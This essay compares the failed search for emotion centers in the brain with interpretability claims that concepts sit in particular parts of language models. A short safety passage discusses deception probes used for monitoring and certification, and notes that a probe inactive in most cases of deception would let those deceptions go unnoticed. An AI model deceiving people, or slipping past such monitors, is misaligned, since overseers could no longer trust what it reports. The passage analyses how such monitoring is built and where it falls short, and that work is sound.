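# What the failed search for emotion centers in the brain implies for locating concepts in neural networks

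## What it means to say that a concept sits somewhere

In 1890 the American psychologist William James asked where in the brain emotions are located, and saw only two possible answers. Either they have "separate and special centres, affected to them alone", or they are processes in the sensory and motor centers that physiologists had already mapped. James leaned toward the second. In his theory, an emotion is the feeling of a bodily change. A frightening sight quickens the heart and tightens the muscles, and fear is the brain's perception of those changes. A brain could therefore produce emotions without any emotion centers, as long as it had areas for the senses, the skin, the muscles and the inner organs.

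Locationism is the view that each emotion category consistently and specifically corresponds to its own brain region or anatomical network. The best-known example pairs fear with the amygdala, a small almond-shaped structure deep in each half of the brain. Psychological constructionism, which is closer to James's view, holds that emotions are made by combining general mental operations that aren't specific to any one emotion. A 2012 meta-analysis of imaging studies found no region that served only one emotion, and psychologists still disagree about what that implies.

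Researchers in interpretability, the study of the insides of AI systems, now ask a question of the same form. They look inside a language model for harmfulness, refusal, deception or desperation, and report finding it in a certain layer, a few attention heads or a direction. A localization claim is a statement that a named concept or function sits in an identifiable part or direction. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues, 2024) argues that the two fields share goals, concepts and methods, and that cognitive neuroscience has already met many of the obstacles interpretability faces. How far the parallel goes depends on what each field measures.

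### What a brain scan measures

Most of the evidence on emotion in the living human brain comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which dates from the early 1990s. More active neurons use more energy, fresh blood flows to them, and the extra oxygen in that blood changes the magnetic signal. Researchers infer neural activity from this change. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging* (Soares, Magalhães and colleagues, 2016) reports that the response is slow, peaking five to six seconds after the stimulus and taking about twelve to return to its starting level.

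The image consists of small boxes called voxels. *fMRI Beyond the Clinic* (2004) compared the voxel of its day to a grain of rice and put about 150,000 of them in a typical brain. *Gene transcription profiles associated with inter-modular hubs and connection distance* (2016) estimated that even a voxel of one cubic millimeter contains one to two million neurons and other cells. How well the signal tracks energy use inside a voxel is also unsettled. In December 2025, Samira Epp and colleagues reported that oxygen metabolism had changed in the opposite direction from the signal in about 40% of the voxels with a significant signal change, according to an abstract that Neuroscience News reprinted. That figure is disputed because oxygen estimates for single voxels are noisy. With that noise taken into account, most voxels can't be confidently classified as changing in the same direction as the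 signal or the opposite one.

A voxel's signal means little by itself, since living tissue uses oxygen all the time. Researchers therefore compare two conditions. For example, a volunteer looks at frightened faces and then at neutral ones, and software tests at every voxel whether the signal was stronger for the frightened faces. The result is a contrast, written A > B, where A is the frightened faces and B is the neutral ones. If B were a blank screen, the contrast would also include the brain's response to faces in general. This method tests each voxel separately, and *Multivoxel Pattern Analysis for fMRI Data* (2012) describes it as the gold standard of fMRI research, though one with several limitations.

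Papers seldom print the whole map of results. They list peak coordinates, the points where the difference between conditions was most reliable, in a standard coordinate system that lets readers compare heads of different shapes. Meta-analyses of imaging studies usually pool these lists. Wager, Lindquist and Kaplan (2007), in *Meta-analysis of functional neuroimaging data*, give false positives as one reason for pooling. A single map involves 50,000 to 100,000 voxel tests, often with weak correction for chance, and they estimated that 663 of the peaks reported in 195 studies of long-term memory, about 17%, were false positives.

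The analyst puts the peaks from all the studies into one standard brain and counts how many fall within 10 or 15 millimeters of each voxel. A computer then scatters the same number of peaks at random, thousands of times, to find out how high the counts would get by chance. Voxels with counts higher than chance would produce go on the final map. In early versions of the method, a study that reported many peaks could dominate the result. In one example from Wager and colleagues, one paper contributed 26 peaks and another contributed two. Their revised version counts how many studies' maps have a peak near each voxel, rather than the total number of peaks.

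Pooling brain-imaging experiments tends to discard how strong each activation was. In *Consistent activation differences versus differences in consistent activation*, Küppers, Cieslik and colleagues (2024) tested how much this matters by making the same comparison, for example emotional faces against neutral ones, in two ways. The first pooled experiments that had compared the two conditions directly. The second pooled experiments that had compared each condition with a baseline, one pool per condition, and then compared the pools. The second method found fewer regions, especially where both conditions activated the same area. So if fear and anger both reliably activate a region, but fear activates it much more strongly, the second method can miss the difference.

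### What a transformer is made of

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 96 of them in OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3. After the final layer, the model converts the last vector into a probability for every possible next token.

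Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave the description of the middle part that most interpretability researchers now use. Each token has a running activity vector, the residual stream, which goes from the bottom of the stack to the top. A layer reads from the stream, computes something, and writes its result back by adding it. With x for the stream as it enters a layer, and leaving out some rescaling, the step is:

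x(next) = x + attention(x) + feedforward(x + attention(x))

Because every step is an addition, whatever one layer writes stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it. The final vector is therefore a sum, so researchers can work out how much each part contributed directly to a given next word.

The attention step consists of several attention heads that work in parallel, each moving information between tokens. In "Mary lost her keys, so she", a head might take information from "Mary" and add it to the stream at "she". The feed-forward step works on one token at a time, and its units are the neurons. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) reserves the word "neuron" for a single number in this step, taken just after the network has applied a nonlinear function to it. Such a neuron, which only loosely resembles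 a brain cell, responds to some pattern in the stream and, when active, adds its own fixed vector to the stream.

Layers, heads and neurons are components that the architecture contains before training starts. A direction, by contrast, is a fixed weighting over many neurons, or over the many numbers of the residual stream. If each number is multiplied by its weight and the products are added up, the total measures how strongly the activity points in that direction. Directions are the more natural unit inside the stream. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole stream, along with the matrices that read and write it, would not change the model's behavior. The 1,207th number in the stream is therefore not a special location. Individual neurons are somewhat less arbitrary as locations, because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately. Yet a single neuron often responds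 to several unrelated concepts, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*. A network can hold more concepts than it has neurons if it stores them along directions that are nearly perpendicular to one another.

Researchers can read each of these numbers exactly, rerun the same input, and change one number while holding the rest fixed. Nobody can do that with a human brain. Three tools use this access.

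A probe is a simple classifier that reads a concept from the network's internal activity. A researcher might collect a thousand honest statements and a thousand deceptive ones, record the network's activity at layer 20 for each, and train the classifier to tell them apart. If it also correctly sorts statements that were not in its training data, then information about deception is available at layer 20. Zhang and colleagues warn that high accuracy does not show that the model uses that information.

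Ablation tests whether a network uses a particular component or direction. The researcher removes or silences it, typically by setting it to zero or to its average value, and looks at what the network then fails to do. Zhang and colleagues rate this kind of intervention as the gold standard for finding the responsible part, but note that it takes a lot of compute, because every part needs a separate run, and that it can introduce artifacts.

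In steering, the researcher instead adds a direction v to the stream x, giving x + αv, where α sets the dose, and watches how the model's behavior changes. If adding a "refusal" direction makes a model turn down a request for a cake recipe, then that direction can cause refusal, at least at that dose.

### Consistency, specificity and selectivity

"The amygdala is active in fear" can mean several things, and so can "this head is active when the model refuses". In the invented counts below, each column covers 100 trials, and each cell gives the number in which the part was active.

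| Part | Fear | Anger | Disgust | No emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| C | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 60 | 30 | 25 | 10 |

Consistency means that a part is active whenever the state is present. The fear column shows this as the probability of activity given fear, and A and B are fully consistent. Specificity means that a part is active for that state and no other, which the rows show. A and C are both specific to fear, although C is inactive in four out of five fear trials. D is neither consistent nor specific, but it is selective, which means that it is active more often for one state than for others, though not only for that state. It is active twice as often for fear as for anger. Strict locationism predicts a part like A for every emotion.

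The literature uses these words loosely. For example, *Data Triangulation in Consumer Neuroscience* explains specificity as whether a region is "selective for" a mental process, which would put A and D in the same category.

Specificity is also harder to establish, because it depends on which columns the table has. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead, shows up in studies of how people think about themselves, and a reader who knew only those studies might think it was dedicated to self-reflection. Wager and colleagues found that studies of physical pain, emotion and long-term memory also report peaks there. Without specificity, activity in the region is weak evidence of self-reflection. Inferring a mental process from brain activity in this way is called reverse inference.

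In a neural network, a direction gives some score on every token, so the researcher has to choose the threshold above which it counts as "active". A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but also detects fewer real cases. High specificity therefore means little unless we also know how many real cases the direction misses at the same threshold.

### One component, a set of components, or a direction

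Localization claims about networks come in three kinds, and they differ in what they expect from an experiment.

The simplest claim is that the concept sits in one component, such as an attention head, a neuron or a layer. If that is right, ablating that component alone should remove the behavior that depends on the concept and leave the rest of the model working more or less as before. The closest counterpart in neuroscience is the claim that an emotion sits in a single brain region, such as fear in the amygdala.

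Other claims are about a set of components that work together. Zhang and colleagues describe a well-known case in which a model completes "The Space Needle is in" with "Seattle". Feed-forward blocks in early layers retrieve the fact at the tokens that name the building, and attention later carries it to the end of the sentence. Ablating one member of such a set may have a small or large effect, depending on how the members share the work, so the fair test is to keep the set, disable everything else, and see whether the behavior persists. A set can also have properties that its members lack. Five parts like C, each active in a different fifth of the fearful trials, would together be both consistent and specific. Locationism allows for this too, since it covers anatomical networks as well as single regions.

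A direction claim identifies a concept with a weighting over neurons, each of which may be as unremarkable as D. Suppose there are a hundred parts like D, each active or silent independently of the others. About 60 of them are active in a fearful trial and about 30 in an angry one, so a rule that calls fear whenever more than 45 are active would be wrong roughly once in a thousand trials. The sum is very nearly consistent and specific, even though no single part is either. Real neurons are not independent, so the real gain is smaller, but the principle still holds. It is the idea behind a distributed code, in which the information lies in the joint activity of many units that each carry little information alone. The corresponding ablation removes the direction from the stream and leaves every component in place.

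These claims overlap. A single neuron is itself a direction, with a weight of one on that neuron and zero on all the others. A direction also usually has a location in the ordinary sense, because researchers find it at a certain layer and often at a certain token.

### Why the place matters for safety

Elhage and colleagues began their work out of concern that a large model's makers and users still discover abilities they hadn't known about, some of them harmful, years after it was trained. If the relevant concepts have known places in the model, researchers can look there without waiting for the behavior to appear.

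Monitoring is the least demanding use. A probe for deception runs while the model works and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Lapses in consistency let deceptions go unnoticed, and lapses in specificity cause false alarms that somebody has to check. Editing is more demanding, because removing a harmful tendency by changing a few attention heads requires that the tendency depend on those heads and that little else depend on them. Vilas and colleagues caution that a study can find a component with a causal effect without establishing what the component does, in which case the edit may not work as expected.

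Certification has the strictest requirement. An inspector who sees a low score in the right place concludes that the model is not deceiving anyone. This conclusion is justified only if that place is active in every case of deception, including kinds that nobody thought to test. An inspector who relied on a part like C would miss four cases in five.

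## The case that each emotion has its own center in the brain

Locationists usually argue from evolution. They hold that fear, anger, disgust, sadness and happiness are natural kinds, categories that exist whether or not anyone has a word for them, as gold and silver do. Each emotion, they argue, helped our ancestors with a recurring problem. An animal that had to learn for itself that predators are dangerous, or that rotten meat is bad to eat, would have left few descendants. If natural selection built a separate mechanism for each problem, it makes sense to look for those mechanisms in the brain.

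The psychologists behind this view emphasized different things. Carroll Izard argued that infants are born with a small set of emotions, which they later combine with thoughts and memories. Jaak Panksepp looked for circuits deep in the brain that humans share with other mammals. Paul Ekman, known for research on facial expressions, listed the marks of a basic emotion, including a universal signal, a rapid and automatic onset, and presence in other primates. He also wrote that "there must be unique physiological patterns for each emotion" in the central nervous system. Celeghin, Diano and colleagues, who defend basic emotions, point out in *Basic Emotions in Human Neuroscience* (2017) that Ekman wrote of patterns and never assigned each emotion to a single area. Some natural-kind theorists expect to find the patterns mainly in the heart, skin and gut, and don't claim that each emotion has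 its own center in the brain.

Researchers who did look for single regions settled on four pairings:

- Fear goes with the amygdala.
- Disgust goes with the insula, a fold of cortex hidden inside each side of the brain. It handles signals from the stomach and mouth, and disgust may have grown out of a reflex for rejecting bad food.
- Anger goes with the orbitofrontal cortex, which lies just above the eye sockets.
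- Sadness goes with the anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of each hemisphere toward the front. The review *An Integrative Way for Studying Neural Basis of Basic Emotions With fMRI* gives the reasons: the region helps to produce the sounds of crying, and studies also link it to pain and depression.

Happiness has no standard partner. The evidence for the four is very uneven, and fear has by far the most.

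### Conditioning, stimulation and brain damage

In the 1930s Heinrich Klüver and Paul Bucy removed the temporal lobes of rhesus monkeys, and the animals became willing to approach snakes. The Martinos Center's *It's All in the Eyes* traces the link between the amygdala and fear to Klüver and Bucy's report. But the temporal lobes contain much more than the amygdala, so the operation couldn't show which part's removal changed the monkeys' behavior.

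Experiments on rats were more precise. In fear conditioning, as Phelps and LeDoux (2005) describe it, the experimenter plays a tone and gives the animal an electric shock. Later the tone alone triggers defensive behavior and changes in the heart and hormones. This research implicated circuits into and through the amygdala as essential for acquiring, storing and expressing the fear memory. Findings in humans are similar. A neutral tone activates the amygdala more after researchers have paired it with blasts of noise, and people with amygdala damage sweat less than others in response to such a tone.

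Researchers use electrical stimulation to test whether activity in a region is enough to produce the emotion linked to it. Stimulating a rat's amygdala makes the animal retreat and startle more at loud sounds. In patients, stimulating the insula can cause nausea and bad tastes, though it can also cause twitching, or warmth and tingling in the lips and fingers. Stimulating the orbitofrontal cortex of cats and rats inhibits aggression, the opposite of what we would expect if that region produced anger.

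The largest recent set of human data provides only modest support for the locationist view. *Symptomatic Emotional Responses and Changes in Networks Elicited by Direct Electrical Stimulation* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reviews 500 people with epilepsy whose surgeons had implanted electrodes, with about 10,000 contacts in all, to find the source of their seizures. Three-second pulses produced an emotion at 201 contacts, or 2%. After the team excluded responses that might have been part of a seizure, 85 contacts in 29 patients remained, and 35 of those produced fear. Only one of the 35 was in the amygdala. More than a third were in the hippocampus, a neighboring structure best known for its role in memory, and others were in the insula and the frontal and temporal lobes.

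These proportions partly reflect where the surgeons chose to put electrodes, and current can affect areas connected to the one it enters. A locationist can argue that some of the pulses delivered elsewhere reached the amygdala indirectly. But if effects spread that easily, fear after a pulse in the amygdala is also poor evidence that the amygdala itself produced the fear.

Damage to a brain region can show what a person can no longer do without it. People with damage to the insula and the nearby basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, recognize disgust less well in faces and report feeling less of it. This fits the pairing of disgust with the insula, although the damage also includes the basal ganglia. Damage to the orbitofrontal cortex tends to make people more irritable. Celeghin and colleagues count this in favor of pairing that region with anger, but if the region produced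 anger, damage to it should make people less angry. The finding fits better with a region that restrains anger. The evidence on sadness has the same problem, since one study found that patients with damage in and around the anterior cingulate cried more readily at sad events.

### The patient S.M.

The most striking human evidence comes from one woman, known as S.M., who has lost both amygdalae but has normal intelligence, memory and language. When she was 44, Feinstein, Adolphs and colleagues tried to frighten her, as they report in *The Human Amygdala and the Induction and Experience of Fear* (2011).

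The researchers began at an exotic pet store. S.M. had told them for years that she hated snakes and spiders and tried to avoid them. In the store she went straight to the snakes, held one for more than three minutes and rubbed its scales. She asked 15 times whether she could touch one of the larger snakes, although an employee kept telling her that they might bite. Someone had to stop her from touching a tarantula. On a scale from 0 to 10, her reported fear never rose above 2. When they asked why she wanted to touch something dangerous that she claimed to hate, she said it was curiosity.

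At a haunted house, S.M. walked ahead of a group of strangers and called to them to follow. Actors dressed as monsters made the others scream, but she laughed, tried to talk to the actors and poked one in the head. Her fear ratings stayed at 0, though she reported a lot of excitement. She also watched ten frightening film clips, which hardly scared her. Clips mixed in to produce other emotions made her laugh or cry out in disgust at the right moments. She said most people would find the frightening clips scary, so she seemed to understand what fear is.

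For three months a handheld device prompted her at random times to rate the strength of her feelings on 50 emotion terms. Over 156 entries she consistently gave the lowest possible rating to six of them: afraid, scared, fearful, nervous, guilty and ashamed. In the past, people had threatened her with a knife and with a gun, and she had nearly died in an episode of domestic violence. She remembered being upset and angry at those times, but not afraid.

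The simplest localization claim predicts this kind of result, but Feinstein and colleagues drew a narrower conclusion than "fear is in the amygdala". S.M. can still see a snake, and her brainstem and hypothalamus can still organize a fear response. They argued that she lacks the link between seeing the snake and that response. The amygdala would then trigger fear of things in the outside world, and they expected that a danger inside the body, such as a heart attack, could cause fear without it. Later tests of patients with similar damage are relevant to that prediction.

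The study is limited to one person, S.M., and the team couldn't record her heart rate or sweating in the store or the haunted house. No healthy volunteers kept the same diary for comparison. Guilt and shame were at the bottom of S.M.'s diary along with fear, so her loss may extend a little beyond fear. A brain region can also be necessary for only one emotion but active during several. S.M. can feel disgust without an amygdala, but in other people the amygdala may still be active during disgust, and testing that requires recordings from intact brains.

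### What three meta-analyses found before 2012

Three teams pooled imaging studies to test whether different emotions activate different brain regions. Phan (2002), in *Functional neuroanatomy of emotion*, collected 761 activation peaks from 55 studies, divided the brain into 20 regions and compared their responses to each emotion. Fear activated the amygdala, and sadness was associated with activity in the subcallosal cingulate, a lower part of the anterior cingulate. Happiness and disgust both activated the basal ganglia.

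A year later, a team in Cambridge, England, pooled 106 studies and analyzed them in two ways. In the first, a computer divided the brain into eight blocks with three planes, then moved the planes to find the block where two emotions differed most in their share of peaks. Fear, disgust and anger all differed from one another, but happiness and sadness did not. The second method identified the region that the largest proportion of studies had reported for each emotion.

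In *Neuroimaging Support for Discrete Neural Correlates of Basic Emotions* (2010), Vytal and Hamann analyzed 83 studies voxel by voxel. Because the exact position of each reported peak of brain activity is uncertain, they replaced it with a probability distribution over the surrounding area, then added up the distributions and tested the totals against chance. The resulting maps differed somewhere for all ten pairs of the five emotions.

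| Emotion | 2002 (55 studies) | 2003 (106 studies) | 2010 (83 studies, largest cluster) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear | Amygdala | Amygdala | Amygdala |
| Disgust | Basal ganglia | Insula and part of the basal ganglia | Insula and adjoining frontal cortex |
| Anger | None singled out | Lateral orbitofrontal cortex | Lower frontal cortex |
| Sadness | Subcallosal cingulate | Not distinguished from happiness | Medial frontal cortex |
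| Happiness | Basal ganglia | Not distinguished from sadness | Right superior temporal cortex |

The standard pairing therefore appears three times out of three for fear, and twice each for disgust and anger. The count for anger includes the 2010 cluster because it lies in an area that the Cambridge team had classed as lateral orbitofrontal. For sadness, the pairing appears once, or twice if we generously count the 2010 map. Celeghin and colleagues read that map as including the rear of the anterior cingulate, but Phan had found a different part.

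The three results aren't independent either. Only 30 of the 83 studies in the 2010 analysis were newer than those the Cambridge team had used, so the teams were partly pooling the same experiments. The method also mattered. When Vytal and Hamann applied their own method to the Cambridge studies, they could distinguish all ten pairs of emotions, including happiness and sadness. In seven of the ten pairs, at least one of the three largest clusters from their main analysis reappeared.

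There is good evidence that the regions don't reflect only the type of stimulus. The stimuli did differ between emotions. Many of the fear studies used photographs of faces, for example, while many of the sadness studies used sad films or memories. But when Vytal and Hamann reran the analysis on face studies alone, they found a cluster for each emotion that overlapped with the largest one from the full analysis.

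But they showed only that the maps can be told apart, which is a weaker finding than specificity. The left amygdala also appears on their maps for disgust and anger, in clusters about a quarter and 2% as large, respectively, as the one for fear. In the terms used earlier, that makes the amygdala selective for fear. In the *Supplementary Materials* to the 2012 meta-analysis, Lindquist likewise grants that several earlier teams consistently found the amygdala active in fear, but notes that Phan's data also showed it active in happiness and sadness.

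Celeghin and colleagues reply that strict specificity is the wrong test. The primary visual cortex also responds to sound and touch, but nobody concludes from this that vision has no basis in the brain. They propose that a region can serve several functions, depending on which other regions it interacts with. In their imaging research, the amygdala's activity rose and fell with that of visual areas when volunteers saw fearful faces, and with that of areas further forward when they saw happy faces. I think this is a reasonable defense of basic emotions, but it requires giving up the idea that each emotion has its own region.

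### Cell groups too small for a scanner

Locationists can also argue that imaging is too coarse. Two groups of cells with opposite functions could sit inside a single voxel and look like one active spot. Researchers can separate such groups in mice using optogenetics. They pick out cells by a gene that is active in those cells but not in their neighbors, make them produce a light-sensitive protein, and switch them on or off with light.

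Much of this work comes from David Anderson's laboratory at the California Institute of Technology, which studies a small cluster of cells in the hypothalamus, at the base of the brain. In 2011 the laboratory used light to activate cells there, which made male mice attack females and even an inflated glove. Silencing the cells reduced fighting between males. In 2015 the laboratory reported that activating a different group of cells, in another part of the cluster, produced defensive behavior such as freezing, and that mice without those cells defended themselves less against a predator. In 2024 it reported on cells in the cluster whose activity builds up and fades slowly, in step with how aggressive a male mouse is. When the researchers stimulated a few of these cells with pulses of light, the effects added up and outlasted the light.

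These results are much stronger evidence than a peak on a brain scan, because the researchers controlled the cells and saw the behavior change. But they don't restore the four pairings. The cells for attack and for defense are close together in the hypothalamus, which isn't in any of the pairings, and in 2014 the same laboratory found cells that promote attack in the amygdala, the supposed center of fear. The attack cells in the hypothalamus also affect more than one behavior. Stimulating them weakly made males mount other mice, and only stronger stimulation made them attack.

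Fear may also divide into several systems. *The Biology of Fear* (Adolphs, 2013) describes evidence for separate circuits for fear of pain, predators and aggressive members of the same species, each running through different parts of the amygdala and hypothalamus. The same gene marks the predator circuit in several species. Adolphs considers this progress in understanding fear and sees no reason to drop the word as long as the number of circuits stays small.

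Unlike S.M., who could tell researchers that she wasn't afraid, the mice can't report whether they feel anything. A mouse that attacks a glove under blue light may be angry, or the light may have set off the movements of attack without any anger. Mice do avoid places where researchers have switched on their defensive cells, which suggests that the experience is unpleasant, but avoidance is also a behavior. Adolphs defines fear as the internal state that connects threats to defensive responses. That state can cause a conscious feeling of being afraid, but is distinct from it. By this definition, the mouse experiments are direct evidence about fear, but they leave open where, or whether, a mouse's brain produces the feeling.

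## The 2012 meta-analysis and the case that emotions are built from general parts

The meta-analyses published between 2002 and 2010 tested whether different emotions produce different brain maps. Kristen Lindquist, Tor Wager, Hedy Kober, Eliza Bliss-Moreau and Lisa Feldman Barrett set a stricter test in *The brain basis of emotion* (2012). They looked for regions that become active for one emotion and no other. As constructionists, they expected to find none. *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published their article with commentaries by other researchers, some of whom thought the test unfair.

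### Which studies went in

Lindquist and colleagues began their database in 2005 and added papers from 2006 and 2007 for this article. They kept studies of anger, disgust, fear, happiness or sadness, and left out those that had looked only at pleasant or unpleasant feelings in general. They chose studies designed to isolate a single emotion because these should be the best place to find emotion centers if such centers exist. This choice left them less able to test the full range of their own theory, which also covers other mental states.

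Every contrast compared an emotional condition with a neutral one. The team sorted the contrasts by emotion and by whether the volunteers felt the emotion or perceived it in somebody else. Watching a frightening film counts as experiencing fear, while looking at a photograph of a frightened stranger counts as perceiving it. People can recognize fear in a face without feeling any, so a region might be active in only one of the two cases.

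### The three tests

The first test, a density analysis, looked for voxels where one emotion produced activity within 10 millimeters more consistently than the average of the other four. It corrected for the number of studies on each emotion and for how much activity those studies reported across the whole brain. The second correction limits what the test can show, because the test can favor one emotion in a region that another emotion activates just as often. Suppose that 40 out of 100 fear contrasts and 40 out of 100 anger contrasts report a peak near the amygdala, while 10 fear contrasts and 25 anger contrasts report one at a typical spot elsewhere in the brain. The amygdala's rate is then four times the background rate for fear but only 1.6 times for anger, so the analysis could favor fear.

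A chi-square test fills this gap by ignoring the rest of the brain and comparing the proportion of one emotion's contrasts that show activity near the voxel with the proportion for the other emotions. In the example, both proportions are 40%, so the test would show no difference. Lindquist and colleagues called a region selective for an emotion only if it passed both tests. A region that failed might still have a real preference that a few dozen contrasts were not enough to detect.

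Neither test can show whether an emotion or the way of producing it caused the activity. To separate the two, the team used stepwise logistic regression, which predicts whether a contrast will report activity in a region from both the emotion and the method, such as photographs, films or personal memories. Each variable gets an odds ratio, and a ratio of two means that the odds of activity are twice as high when that variable is present. The stepwise procedure adds or removes variables one at a time and keeps the ones that improve the prediction. If two variables nearly always occur together, the regression can't reliably separate their effects. This is a serious problem for fear, because 53 of the 57 contrasts on perceiving fear used photographs of startled faces. The regression therefore provides little evidence about whether the amygdala responds to other people's fear or to wide eyes.

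None of the three tests measures strict consistency, which would require activity in every instance of fear. A contrast averages over many trials and usually many people, and a study may miss a peak because it had few volunteers. The tests can still show that activity is more common for one emotion than for others.

### How the amygdala did

| Condition | Density analysis | Chi-square test | Regression |
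|---|---|---|---|
| Perceiving fear | More consistent on both sides | No significant difference | More likely on both sides |
| Feeling fear | No reliable increase | No voxels to test | More likely on the right |
| Feeling disgust | More consistent on both sides | More frequent | More likely on both sides |

The amygdala passed the density analysis for perceiving fear but not the chi-square test, so the best-known pairing of an emotion with a brain region wasn't selective, let alone specific. When volunteers felt fear, neither amygdala showed a reliable increase over chance. The amygdala was selective only for disgust, and only when volunteers felt it.

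The regression suggests a possible reason. Activity in the right amygdala was more likely for fear, anger and disgust, which are all highly arousing. Increased activity in the left amygdala was unlikely when volunteers recalled or imagined an event instead of looking at something. Lindquist and colleagues concluded that the amygdala responds to striking things in the outside world. They added that studies of disgust tended to use pictures of things volunteers had rarely seen, such as maggots and mutilated bodies. But by their own count, only 15 of the 43 contrasts on feeling disgust used such pictures, so the unfamiliar pictures explain the disgust results less well than the startled faces explain the fear results.

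These results are hard to reconcile with S.M.'s lack of fear. If the amygdala is necessary for fear, it should be active when people are afraid, whether or not it is also active in disgust. Perhaps nobody in a scanner is very afraid. Lindquist and colleagues doubt this, because the periaqueductal gray, a part of the brainstem that animals need for actions such as freezing and fleeing, was consistently active in their data. That suggests the volunteers felt something, but it doesn't show that they felt anything like the fear of a person at knifepoint.

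Glenn Weisfeld and Peter LaFreniere offer another answer in their commentary. When volunteers prepare to give a speech to an audience, amygdala activity falls. Weisfeld and LaFreniere suggest that the amygdala handles fear of bodily harm, while fear of embarrassment depends on other regions. A meta-analysis that counts both as "fear" would then understate the amygdala's link to fear of bodily harm. Their suggestion fits S.M.'s behavior around snakes and monsters, but accepting it means giving up the claim that all fear has one center.

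### The other three pairings

The insula came closest to its assigned role, which was disgust. The right front insula was more consistently active when people perceived disgust than when they perceived other emotions, but only four voxels there were selective. The left front insula was more consistently active when people felt disgust than when they felt other emotions. But the regression linked the left side most strongly to feeling anger, and the right side to paying attention to one's own feelings. Other studies have found the same region active when people notice their own movements, when their stomachs are stretched, and during orgasm. Lindquist and colleagues think it is involved in awareness of the body, which is usually part of disgust.

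The density analysis didn't link the orbitofrontal cortex to anger, though the region's outer parts showed some selectivity for disgust. The regression found that activity in the left orbitofrontal cortex was more likely when volunteers felt anger, and the authors grant that this result, taken alone, partly supports the locationist pairing. But anger also went with activity in the left insula and several other areas of the left frontal and temporal lobes, so the association wasn't unique to the orbitofrontal cortex.

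The evidence for a dedicated brain region was weakest for sadness. No part of the anterior cingulate was more consistently active for sadness than for the other emotions. Its lower part was more likely to be active when the task was mentally demanding, such as when volunteers had to rate their feelings.

Across the whole brain, every region that was active for one emotion was also active for at least one other. This is the article's best-known result, but it's less decisive than it sounds. A region is specific to an emotion only if it is active for no other, and pooled data will almost always contain exceptions. If each contrast had just a 5% chance of a stray peak near a given voxel, 50 contrasts on other emotions would produce at least one such peak 92% of the time, so even a true fear center could fail the test. The failures of selectivity are better evidence against the four pairings,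 because a few stray peaks wouldn't cause them.

The method may also be too coarse. A sphere with a radius of 10 millimeters has more than twice the volume of an amygdala, so a peak in neighboring tissue can count toward the amygdala. The amygdala also contains 15 separate clusters of cells, as Weisfeld and LaFreniere point out. In another commentary, Fausto Caruana and Vittorio Gallese describe their team's experiment electrically stimulating the insula of macaque monkeys. Stimulating the front part made the animals grimace in disgust and refuse food, while stimulating a part further back made them smack their lips, a friendly gesture among macaques. A researcher who recorded both simply as "insula" would conclude that the region was not specialized for any one emotion.

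Lindquist and colleagues accept that finer methods might reveal specialized cells but don't expect them to. They argue that even in the primary visual cortex, one of the most specialized areas known, single neurons join different groups for different functions. Even if they are right about that, the macaque results are direct evidence of a division that pooled scans would miss.

### Is selectivity enough?

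Stephan Hamann, co-author of the 2010 meta-analysis that distinguished all ten pairs of emotions, attributed the disagreement partly to method. His team had compared emotions two at a time, while Lindquist's compared each emotion with the average of the rest. A region might be active in 50% of contrasts for fear, anger, disgust and happiness, but in only 10% for sadness. Its activity would easily separate fear from sadness, but fear would barely stand out against the 40% average of the other four emotions. With enough regions like this, researchers could distinguish every pair of emotions without finding a center for any of them. The two results are therefore compatible, and only the 2012 comparison comes close to testing the four pairings of emotions with brain regions.

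Hamann also objected that the article tested only the simplest kind of locationism. He wrote that most imaging researchers already accepted that emotions involve networks of two or more regions and wouldn't claim that the amygdala responds only to fear. Ross Buck, another commentator, called the article's locationist model a "straw man". But the idea did have supporters. David Sander, who is not a constructionist, describes it as a common view that the amygdala is at the center of a "fear system".

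The philosopher Andrea Scarantino agrees that the one-to-one pairings are false but denies that this counts against basic emotions. Like Celeghin and colleagues, he argues that a region's function depends on which other regions it is working with. A region could therefore be specialized for disgust whenever it joins the disgust network, even if it does something else at other times.

This position is coherent, but it implies that reverse inference from a single region is unreliable. If the insula is involved in disgust as part of some networks and in sensing a full stomach as part of others, an observer can't tell from a scan of the insula alone which is happening.

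### What emotions are made of, according to constructionists

Lindquist and colleagues think emotions are more like dishes than like organs. The same few ingredients go into all of them, in different amounts, and into mental states that aren't emotions at all. Their version of constructionism, the conceptual act model, has four ingredients:

- Core affect is the brain's representation of what is happening in the body, which people often experience as feeling good or bad, and as being more or less worked up.
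- Conceptualization uses memories of past experiences to make sense of those sensations. A racing heart might become a symptom of illness, a vague restlessness, anger or fear, depending on the situation and on what the person has lived through.
- Language supplies words such as "anger". A person who is angry may shout, hit someone, go very still or smile. Because these episodes have so little in common, the authors argue, people need the word to hold the category together.
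- Executive attention selects which sensations, sights and memories get used, and suppresses others. It needn't be deliberate.

The model assigns each ingredient to a spread-out set of brain regions. All four supposed emotion centers belong to core affect, so the model predicts that each will be active in many emotions. Conceptualization uses a network that is also active when people remember the past or imagine the future. Language and executive attention depend mostly on parts of the frontal and temporal lobes that locationists don't usually associate with emotion. The meta-analysis found activity in regions from all of these sets across the emotion studies.

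An earlier analysis had suggested a similar grouping. In 2008, Kober and colleagues used a computer to sort brain regions into six groups, based on which regions tended to be active in the same studies. Celeghin and colleagues note that some of those studies didn't distinguish between emotions. The groups fit the four ingredients only roughly. Two matched core affect, two matched conceptualization, and language and executive attention shared one. The sixth, in the visual areas at the back of the brain, matched nothing in the model. When visual areas also turned up often in the 2012 meta-analysis, the authors proposed adding an ingredient for sensations from the outside world.

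### The amygdala as a detector of what matters

In the constructionist view, the amygdala signals that something in the environment is salient, meaning it may matter to the person and deserves attention. It is most active when the rest of the brain can't easily predict what a thing is, what it's worth or what to do about it. Snakes are salient in this sense, but so is anything new, uncertain or strange.

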